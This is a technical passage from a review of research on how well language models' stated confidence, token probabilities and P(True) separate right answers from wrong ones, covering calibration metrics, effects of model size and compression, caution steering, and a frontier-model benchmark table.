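Shen also asked which models could answer without review if at most 20% of the answers they kept could be wrong. For each possible confidence cutoff, the procedure counts the errors among answers at or above it on the 200 questions set aside. It then calculates a plausible upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for the number of cutoffs tried, and certifies the cutoff if that limit is no more than 20%. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, provided that later questions are of the same kind.

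This standard is hard to meet with a small sample. With 20 possible cutoffs, for example, a cutoff needs at least 27 answers above it to pass at 20%, and at least 57 to pass at 10%, even if all of those answers are correct.

Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certificate at 20%, and none did at 10%. Two of the three passed mainly because the models were accurate. Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.8% of its science answers and got 8.1% of them wrong, compared with 8.2% if it had kept them all. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.3%, which lowered its error rate from 12.1% to 10.8%.

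In the third case, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Qwen2.5-14B kept 43.6% of its answers about misconceptions, and its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%. After correction, a stated confidence of 100 became 0.94 and a stated 90 became 0.696, just below the cutoff of 0.702. The model gave 90 to a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence, so the procedure sent the question to a person. The difference between 90 and 100 was informative for this model, although a user who took the numbers literally would have accepted both.

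A confidence cutoff chosen on one set of questions can fail on another. Shen took the cutoff at which Llama3.1-8B met the 20% error limit on science questions and applied it to the questions about misconceptions. The cutoff let through 95.9% of the answers, and 49.6% of those were wrong, almost the same as the model's overall error rate of 49.3%.

### Round numbers

One possible reason for such weak discrimination is that models choose from a handful of round numbers. Dai and Wang found this pattern in six larger models, and changing the scale did not remove it. When they asked for a number from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of one model's replies were clearly outside the range. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' replies stayed near the top instead of spreading out over the new range.

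This suggests that the numbers partly reflect which numerals are common in training text. But crowding can't fully explain the small models' results. Shen's small models used about as many different values as the six larger models, which had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, averaged over three sets of questions that included school mathematics. The questions differ from Shen's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well with only a few numbers.

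### Replies that software can't read

Sometimes a small model doesn't give a confidence score at all. Llama3.2-1B followed Shen's format in only 27.7% of its replies, though software that accepted looser formatting recovered a score from 71.6%. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) examined this problem in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with five question sets and five prompt wordings. With one wording, their software could read a confidence score in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about the sentiment of short texts. With three of the other wordings, the share ranged from 29% to 100% across the five sets.

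Missing scores matter because the replies that software can read may differ from the rest. If a model leaves out the number more often when a question is hard, AUROC will be based mostly on the easier ones. An average over all the prompts would hide this problem, because Mistral-7B would give a number in 60% to 70% of its replies, which might seem acceptable.

Grading software can also misread answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee's grader looked for the chosen letter at the start of each reply. When they asked five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, many replies began with words such as "Let" or "First", and the grader marked them wrong. Accuracy appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. The researchers then added "Final answer:" to the end of the same text and made each model choose a letter, which restored the accuracy. An AUROC calculated from the faulty grades would have been a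 poor measure of whether confidence tracked the right answers.

### Token probabilities in four models

Cacioli tested the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 5,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 short factual questions from Natural Questions at each of seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

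On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0, AUROC ranged from 0.760 to 0.847, far above most of Shen's scores for stated confidence. Even Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest AUROC, got 86% of its highest-confidence quarter of answers right, compared with 31% of its lowest-confidence quarter.

This makes the signal useful for deciding when the model should abstain. If a user keeps only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama-3-8B and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the chat version. Gemma-2-9B gains the least, from 62.7% to 80.1%.

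Token probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones even when all the questions are about a single subject, such as geography or history. Cacioli also calculated efficiency, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, within each of six subjects. For all four models, it was above zero in every subject and lowest in science and technology, where it ranged from 0.079 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.256 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. The probabilities could still be reflecting differences in difficulty between narrower kinds of question, such as those about obscure people.

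Cacioli describes token probability as a measure of fluency and does not claim that the model examines its own knowledge. The model may give a familiar fact a higher probability simply because it is familiar. That would be enough to make token probability useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, but it would also explain why a popular misconception can get a high probability.

P(True), for which the model judges its own answer, is another signal that doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested the small model Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge and reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.20 to 0.21 for P(True) and 0.27 for the average token probability of the answer. Better calibration alone could produce that difference, so it doesn't show that P(True) is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

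### A ranking that disappeared

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but this pattern came largely from the software that graded the answers. In that version, the four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures, and Mistral-7B had the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence.

This grader often rejected wordy answers, and some models were wordier than others. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the grader had marked 53% of one model's right answers as wrong, but only 26% of another's. Cacioli then changed the rule to accept any reply containing a listed correct answer, which raised agreement with the human judgements from 0.76 to 0.86. The table shows how the results on TriviaQA changed.

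| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 |

Mistral-7B fell from first to third in efficiency. The rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency went from −1.00 to −0.80, which is weak evidence with only four models. On Natural Questions, the correlation was zero.

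Mistral-7B's AUROC probably fell because the answers that changed from wrong to right had lower token probabilities than its other right answers. While the grader was marking them wrong, low confidence seemed to identify errors when it was partly identifying wordy answers. If training changes the length of a model's answers, this kind of grader can also distort a comparison before and after training, by creating an apparent gain in self-knowledge or hiding a real one.

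The new grader still makes mistakes. In a further check of seven models, people judged 18.4% of the answers the grader had rejected to be correct, and the rate was more than twice as high for some models as for others. The order of the four models could therefore change again. The finding that token probabilities carry information is more secure, because AUROC was well above 0.70 for all four models under both graders.

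### Do small models hold a signal that their words omit?

Shen's models chose among options, while Cacioli's wrote their own answers to different questions, so the gap between an AUROC of about 0.54 and one of about 0.80 could come from the questions rather than the type of confidence. The two results together therefore don't show that small models have information about whether they are right but can't state it. A fair comparison needs both types of confidence measured on the same answers.

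Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in two models of about 2 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM identified the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. They saw each photograph clean and then with six kinds of damage, including blur, glare and low light, at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. On the clean photographs, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.49 using stated confidence and 0.92 using token probabilities.

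The clean photographs provide very little evidence, however, because the model got 99% of them right. The score of 0.92 therefore depends on about one wrong answer, which had a lower token probability than most of the right ones. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97, but it comes from resampling the same answers, so it can't show how much the score would change if the model had made a different error.

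Conditions with more errors are more informative. Under strong glare, where the model got 13% wrong, AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probabilities. In the darkest photographs, where accuracy fell to 22%, token probabilities no longer did better, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.68 for stated confidence.

SmolVLM's results can't confirm the gap, because the model gave a readable confidence score in only one of 15 trial attempts. The example in the prompt, "Confidence: 85", may also have narrowed Qwen2-VL's range of scores.

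A follow-up provides stronger evidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same photographs and averaged AUROC over the conditions that had any errors:

| Version of Qwen2-VL | Accuracy | Stated confidence, AUROC | Token probabilities, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2B, compressed to 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
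| 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The full-precision model made about 180 errors in 1,900 answers, so the gap of 0.39 doesn't depend on a single mistake, although the answers reuse the same 100 photographs. The model's stated confidence did better on calibration error, however, with 0.011 compared with 0.053 for its token probabilities.

The follow-up also casts doubt on the earlier result for dark photographs. The same 2B model got 60% of them right, compared with 22% before. The difference may be due to the new grader, which accepts a reply that only names a dish. If so, the first study counted many right answers as errors, and token probabilities may work better on dark photographs than it suggested.

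Ferdous found that compressing the 2B model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but reduced the AUROC of its token probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80. This matters for small models because people often compress them to fit on their own machines. Cacioli also used compressed models and assumed that compression preserves how token probability relates to accuracy. Ferdous's result is a reason to check that assumption, though Cacioli's models were less heavily compressed.

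Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded stated confidence and token-probability confidence for the same text answers to MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. Five chat models got between 16% and 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence. Llama-3.2-3B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.625 for stated confidence and 0.085 for token probabilities. On the four easier test sets, neither signal was consistently better calibrated.

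These results show that a model's stated confidence can be far too high when its token probabilities are not. The researchers report calibration error but not AUROC, so the results don't establish whether token probabilities identify errors any better. Lowering every stated number by the same amount could remove much of the difference in calibration error. The calibration result also depends on how token confidence is defined. Dividing the chosen letter's probability by the total for all valid letters, instead of using the raw probability, changed ECE by 0.149 on average.

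Kim and Kang report AUROC for both signals on text. Their five chat models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each gave 734 to 1,155 answers on each of four sets of questions. The table shows the averages from their experiment with fixed answers and different prompts:

| Signal | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

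Whether the models seem to know more than they state therefore depends on the prompt. Stated confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones by 0.134 after the bare question, but token probabilities are better by 0.055 after the original prompt. The better signal changed with the prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In eight of those 13, the difference between the signals was larger than chance would explain after both prompts.

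The original prompt is the more natural choice because it gives the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote the answer. Cacioli and Ferdous also measured them this way. With this prompt, small models' token probabilities are a somewhat better signal than their stated confidence. But the gap is far smaller than the one Ferdous found with photographs, and stated confidence is still informative.

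Stated confidence did much better here than in Shen's test. The choice of models can't be the only reason, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. Kim and Kang's models wrote their own answers, while Shen's chose among options and could be right by luck. But lucky guesses alone can't explain scores near 0.50. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40 from four options, getting 10 right. If it gave high confidence to the 60 and low confidence to every guess, its AUROC would still be 0.93. The studies also differ in their questions, prompts and compression, and nobody has yet separated these effects.

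Token probabilities could have a higher AUROC than stated confidence even if both reflect much the same information, because some of it is lost when the model rounds its stated confidence to 80 or 90. A more direct test of whether token probabilities add information is to take answers with the same stated confidence and check whether the right ones have higher token probabilities. Ferdous's first study comes close to this test because Qwen2-VL's stated confidence hardly varied. For text, AUROC averages can't show whether token probabilities add information.

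Kim and Kang also tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer itself. They replaced a model's answer with another one and asked the model to write only the probability. Giving a model its own answer again changed its confidence by at most 0.022, so the procedure made little difference. But stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The models also tended to favour their own wrong answers.

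This suggests that much of the 0.702 comes from differences between questions. A small model may state lower confidence on the kinds of question it often gets wrong, without being able to tell whether a particular answer is right.

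## Are larger models better calibrated, or only right more often?

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that calibration improves as language models get larger. This is now a common assumption, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) cites six papers from 2021 to 2025 in support of it. But larger models also get more answers right, and higher accuracy can lower a model's calibration error even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes.

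### The evidence that size helps

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The models shared an architecture and training procedure, so they differed mainly in size. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and used the probability a model assigned to each option's letter as its confidence in that option. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the models got larger, and also fell when the prompt included a few solved examples.

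They then tested P(True), where a model judges its own answer, on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming. Most measures improved with model size. The researchers suggest that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. Adding more solved examples to the prompt improved calibration but did little for AUROC, so the two could change separately.

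The researchers also trained models to predict their own success from the question alone, an estimate called P(IK), for "I know". A model trained on trivia could partly predict its success at mathematics and programming, though its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. To test whether such a model had learned more than which questions are generally hard, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the estimates contained some information specific to each model.

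Higher accuracy might still explain why ECE fell with size. The researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks, but that correlation could still exist across models of different sizes. If a model is less confident on harder tasks, its ECE can stay low at any accuracy. But if confidence stays high regardless of accuracy, higher accuracy alone can lower ECE. In Shen's tests of stated confidence, confidence stayed high and hardly changed with size, while accuracy rose towards it.

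### How accuracy lowers calibration error

If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and its accuracy a is lower than q, then:

ECE = q − a

A model that always outputs a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0.45 if half its answers are right and 0.05 if 90% are. Its Brier score also improves, from 0.45 to 0.09. AUROC is 0.50 in both cases.

The same thing happens when confidence does carry information. Suppose two models use only confidence scores of 100% and 80%. Each gives 100% to three-quarters of its right answers and to a quarter of its wrong ones, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. They differ only in accuracy, which is 50% for the weaker model and 90% for the stronger one.

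| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers given 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 75% | 96% |
| Share of answers given 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 25% | 75% |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The stronger model's ECE is a tenth of the weaker one's, although confidence depends on whether an answer is right in exactly the same way for both models.

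*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* gives the general rule. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and μ₀ its average confidence in its wrong ones. If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy:

ECE = a·μ₁ + (1 − a)·μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a·(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

The expression in brackets can't be negative, so if μ₁ and μ₀ stay the same, higher accuracy never raises ECE and normally lowers it. In the example, μ₁ is 0.95 and μ₀ is 0.85, so ECE is 0.85 − 0.9a.

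### Comparing models at the same accuracy

The paper that proposed this rule also tests how much it matters in practice. It compares small and large versions of three model families: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. It also compares models with more and less reasoning before the answer. The questions come from five sets covering facts, science and logical reasoning. The confidence signals are stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten repeated answers.

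Across 40 comparisons, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). But only 15 of the 40 compare models of different sizes, and the other 25 compare amounts of reasoning.

The researchers then used three methods to make the comparison fairer. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have identical accuracy on them. This kept a median of 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.

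Another method keeps every question but changes how much each answer counts. To compare a model with 90% accuracy to one with 50%, it gives each of the stronger model's right answers a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and each wrong answer a weight of 50/10, or 5. The right answers together then carry half the total weight, and the wrong answers the other half. In the two-model example above, this weighting raises the stronger model's ECE from 0.04 to 0.40, the same as the weaker model's.

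In the remaining method, each model rates its own answer and the other model's, so both judge the same set of answers, with the same share correct.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA. Each cell gives the ECE of the smaller model, then the larger.

| Family and signal | No matching | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, stated confidence | 0.328, 0.206 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.328, 0.400 | 0.284, 0.186 |
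| Llama 3.1, stated confidence | 0.299, 0.189 | 0.183, 0.183 | 0.299, 0.295 | 0.236, 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5, P(True) | 0.259, 0.174 | 0.226, 0.219 | 0.259, 0.325 | 0.257, 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1, P(True) | 0.250, 0.156 | 0.144, 0.179 | 0.250, 0.298 | 0.191, 0.159 |

Without matching for accuracy, the larger model has a clear lead in every row. When accuracy is matched and the models rate their own answers, the lead disappears or becomes very small, and in several cases the smaller model does better. For these two families on these questions, the larger models' advantage came mostly from being right more often.

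The larger models still do better when larger and smaller models rate the same answers, so the accuracy of those answers can't explain the difference. But a larger model may recognise a smaller one's mistake because it knows the correct answer. That would make it a better judge of answers in general, not necessarily better at noticing its own errors.

The researchers call it a reversal when the model with the better score before matching has the worse score afterwards. In the comparisons of model size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the confidence signal, the score and the matching method. Three model families and five question sets give 15 comparisons, so 53% means that 8 reversed. If the original ranking had no relation to the matched one, about half would reverse by chance. At the highest rates, the usual comparison of ECE was therefore almost useless for predicting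 which model would score better at equal accuracy.

Some reversals may be due to chance, since many of the gaps are small. The researchers made 720 comparisons, including those between amounts of reasoning, and found 265 reversals. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, only 122 remained reversals in at least 95% of the samples.

The results for GPT-OSS are also doubtful. On TriviaQA, the larger version's stated confidence still appears better calibrated after reweighting, with an ECE of 0.170 compared with 0.311. But these scores are identical to those in a separate comparison in the paper, which matches each version to itself with less reasoning. If the researchers reused those scores, they compared the larger model at an accuracy of about 75% with the smaller one at 52%, and the larger model's lower ECE could still come from its higher accuracy.

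### When matching is unfair to the better model

Equalising accuracy can also make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Suppose a large model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. A small model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.10. Reweighting the large model's answers to an accuracy of 50% raises its ECE to 0.40. The small model now appears better calibrated, even though the large model's confidence matched its actual accuracy.

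A reversal therefore doesn't prove that the larger model is worse calibrated. Calibration at a model's real accuracy shows whether its "90%" can be taken literally. How well the model can identify its own errors is measured by AUROC, which stays the same when right and wrong answers are reweighted. The study shows that accuracy confounds the usual comparison, but it reports only ECE and Brier scores, so it doesn't establish whether larger models have better discrimination.

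### Sensitivity and caution in 44 models

Larger models might judge better because they discriminate better, because their level of caution changes, or both. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination and caution separately in 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether an action was sensible, not whether their own answers were right, so the results can't show how well a model knows its own errors. They do show whether discrimination and caution change together as models grow.

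Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The situation has a number v for how far it is from normal, and the tool changes that number by an amount m. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the situation to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

For example, a very hot person has a v of +2, and an ice bath has an m of −2. The bath brings the person back to normal, so ΔU is +2 and the correct answer is yes. A blanket has an m of +1 and would make the person hotter, so ΔU is −1 and the correct answer is no. The main set has 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

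The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's replies:

P(Yes) = σ(a · (ΔU − τ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The slope a is the model's sensitivity, or how strongly its replies depend on the evidence. It is unrelated to the accuracy a in the earlier formulas. The criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A positive τ means the model is too cautious.

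Sensitivity rose with size within most families. In the Qwen3 family, it went from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The exception was Qwen3.5, where sensitivity peaked at 9 billion. Sensitivity on this task also predicted sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act, even after the researchers controlled for model size.

The criterion depended much less on size. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The earlier release accepted about 44% of the helpful actions and 22% of the others, while the later one accepted about 76% and 48%. Their accuracy was similar, at 61% and 64%, but the earlier release was too cautious and the later one too willing to act.

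Within some families, however, larger models were also less cautious. For Qwen3, it is possible to work out approximate values of d′ and c, the standard measures of sensitivity and caution, from the published accuracy figures:

| Qwen3 model | Helpful actions accepted | Other actions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17% | 9% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | 37% | 15% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
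| 14 billion | 37% | 13% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 32 billion | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

From 14 to 32 billion parameters, d′ rises only a little, while c falls from strong caution to none. The larger model accepts many more helpful actions, but it also accepts more than twice as many of the other actions as the smaller model does. Someone who looked only at the helpful actions would greatly overestimate how much the model's judgement had improved. Dong and colleagues find no relation between c and size when they pool all the models, because model families differ so much in caution.

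Some of the caution was a preference for the word "No". The researchers reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant using it. This preference explained most of the apparent caution in four models, including three from the Qwen3.5 family. The other 12 were still too cautious after the researchers allowed for it. P(True) could have the same problem because it also asks the model to choose between a positive and a negative reply.

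The exact values of τ are less reliable than their signs. The models' replies depended on whether an action would help, but hardly on how much. Of the 21 models with the most reliable estimates, nine never answered yes more than half the time at any level of evidence. For those nine, τ comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the observed replies. The researchers therefore rely only on the sign of τ and how it ranks the models.

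### Changing caution without changing sensitivity

Dong and colleagues also changed how cautious a model was without making it larger. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. To find the pattern, they trained a simple classifier to predict the model's own yes and no replies from its activations. The pattern should push the model towards yes.

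On When2Call, where a model must decide whether to call a software tool, steering made all five models in the main test more willing to act. Mistral-Small called the tool on 55% of the questions, up from 37%, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. It called the tool more often both when it should have and when it shouldn't, and its accuracy fell by 3 points. In a wider test of 16 models, 11 became significantly more willing to act, but only four of those also passed both checks that the effect was specific to this pattern.

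The researchers then made the change permanent through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They trained a model to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy, then ran it without steering. The table shows the results on questions they had kept out of training.

| Model | Sensitivity a | Criterion τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
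| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

The criterion shifted a lot in every model, but none of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the researchers could also rule out a change in sensitivity larger than 0.12. They could not rule this out for the other two models, and Mistral-Small's sensitivity may really have fallen.

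The models again became more willing to act in six other tests. In the five where the researchers could calculate a measure of discrimination like AUROC, it stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points when a model started out too cautious, and usually fell when it was already too willing to act. A change in caution alone can therefore change accuracy.

By contrast, training the same four models on the correct answers raised sensitivity to between 1.09 and 1.56, and accuracy by 17 to 24 points. It also moved the criterion close to zero, so both changes contributed to the gain in accuracy. The higher sensitivity did not carry over to the other tests, so the models had improved at this kind of question but not at judging when to act in general.

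These experiments show that caution can change a great deal at a fixed parameter count, with little change in discrimination. So if a large model is less cautious than a small one, its training may be the reason.

### Is self-evaluation as good in small models?

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better than smaller ones at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. They tested five models on TruthfulQA, the academic questions of MMLU, and MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. Accuracy rose with size, but AUROC stayed in a narrow range. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as the smallest model (3 billion parameters) but had a lower AUROC on two of the three sets.

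They scored each model's confidence in nine ways. One was P(True), and two used the answer's token probabilities. For the other six, the model wrote four answers and chose among them or rated them, in some versions with "none of the above" as an option. The main comparison uses the score with the highest AUROC for each model on each set. The table gives the AUROC for P(True), then the highest AUROC of the nine.

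| Model | Parameters | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 billion | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | about 4 billion | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.67 |

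Choosing the best of nine scores makes every model look better than it would in use, because the choice relies on the same answers that determine the AUROC. It can also hide differences between models. On TruthfulQA, P(True) gives an AUROC of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.57 for the 3-billion-parameter model, but choosing the best score for each model raises the smaller one to 0.62 and leaves GPT-4.1 at 0.71.

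The choice also mixes different kinds of signal. On MedMCQA, the best score for four of the five models was a plain token probability, which involves no self-evaluation. GPT-OSS-120B's best score was a token probability on all three sets. Its P(True) was no better than chance, perhaps because the model normally reasons before it answers, while P(True) uses the first token of its judgement.

The central finding still holds if P(True) is the only score, though. The models with about 4 and 9 billion parameters match or slightly beat GPT-4.1 on every set, and the 3-billion-parameter model falls behind only on TruthfulQA. These results don't suggest that a model needs to be large to judge its own answers moderately well, though no P(True) score is above 0.73.

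They are weaker evidence that size makes no difference. With only one model per family, better training in the smaller models could hide a benefit of size. Grading errors could also hide one. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers, including its own, by comparing them with a reference answer. If it wrongly rejected the same share of right answers from every model, those mistakes would make up more of a more accurate model's apparent errors, because that model makes fewer real ones. This would lower its AUROC more.

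AUROC also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty for each model. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a right answer ranged evenly from 0 to 1. A confidence score equal to that chance had an AUROC of 0.83, although it contained no information about the particular answer. If the chances ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.57. It would still match each question's chance exactly, but the questions would be harder to tell apart.

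Many questions in a set may be easy for a small model and many others impossible for it, while most are moderately hard for a large one. The small model could then have the higher AUROC without being better at judging its answers. A different set could favour the large model in the same way, so equal AUROCs at different sizes don't prove equal self-knowledge.

### Trends within families

Results are also mixed within model families. In Shen's tests of stated confidence, AUROC rose with size in Qwen2.5 but stayed close to chance in Llama 3. In Gemma 3, it rose with size on questions about misconceptions but not on science questions.

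Larger models can be more accurate than smaller ones but worse calibrated. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* reports this result on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, using agreement among repeated answers as the measure of confidence. The figures below are from before any matching for accuracy.

| Family | Accuracy, smaller → larger | ECE, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 21.4% → 38.7% | 0.244 → 0.299 |
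| Llama 3.1 | 32.1% → 49.3% | 0.141 → 0.235 |
| GPT-OSS | 40.1% → 47.8% | 0.183 → 0.265 |

In all three families, the larger model's answers gained more in agreement than in accuracy. This may be because larger models store outdated facts more firmly and repeat them more consistently. On TriviaQA, calibration by this measure improved with size in two of the three families and got worse in Qwen2.5. Whether size helps calibration therefore depends partly on the confidence signal and the questions.

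### Does size improve the signal or the stated number?

Small models may already have much of the information about their errors, and larger models may be better at expressing it in their stated confidence. This would explain why stated confidence improves with size in Qwen2.5, while P(True) is about as good in some small models as in GPT-4.1.

Ferdous's tests with food photographs give this idea only limited support. Stated confidence improved more than token probabilities between the uncompressed small model and the compressed larger one, but those models differ in both size and compression. When both models were compressed, token probabilities improved more, with AUROC rising by 0.18, compared with 0.08 for stated confidence.

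In the study by Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) improved on most measures as models grew from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, which also counts against a signal that stays the same at every size. The signal may improve with size at first and then level off, and newer training methods may allow a model of 4 billion parameters to reach a level that required a much larger model in 2022. That would fit both their results and those of Kapikiran and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, prompts and questions, so comparing them can't confirm it.

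## Do the most capable models track their own knowledge, or only how hard a question looks?

Frontier models know more than small ones, but their users still need to know which answers to distrust. A model can help by giving lower confidence to its wrong answers or by declining questions it would get wrong. A model that does either may be drawing on what it knows, or responding to signs of difficulty that any reader of the question could see.

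### Stated confidence in fifteen frontier models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. One of the researchers wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, calculations with several steps, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions. One of the unknowable questions asks for the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

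Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100% that its answer was right. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models scored worse.

A Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the table includes the score each model would get if it always gave its average accuracy as its confidence. This baseline is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. The last column shows how far the model's actual score is below the baseline, which equals resolution minus reliability.

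| Model | Accuracy | Brier | Constant forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.007 |
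| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
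| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
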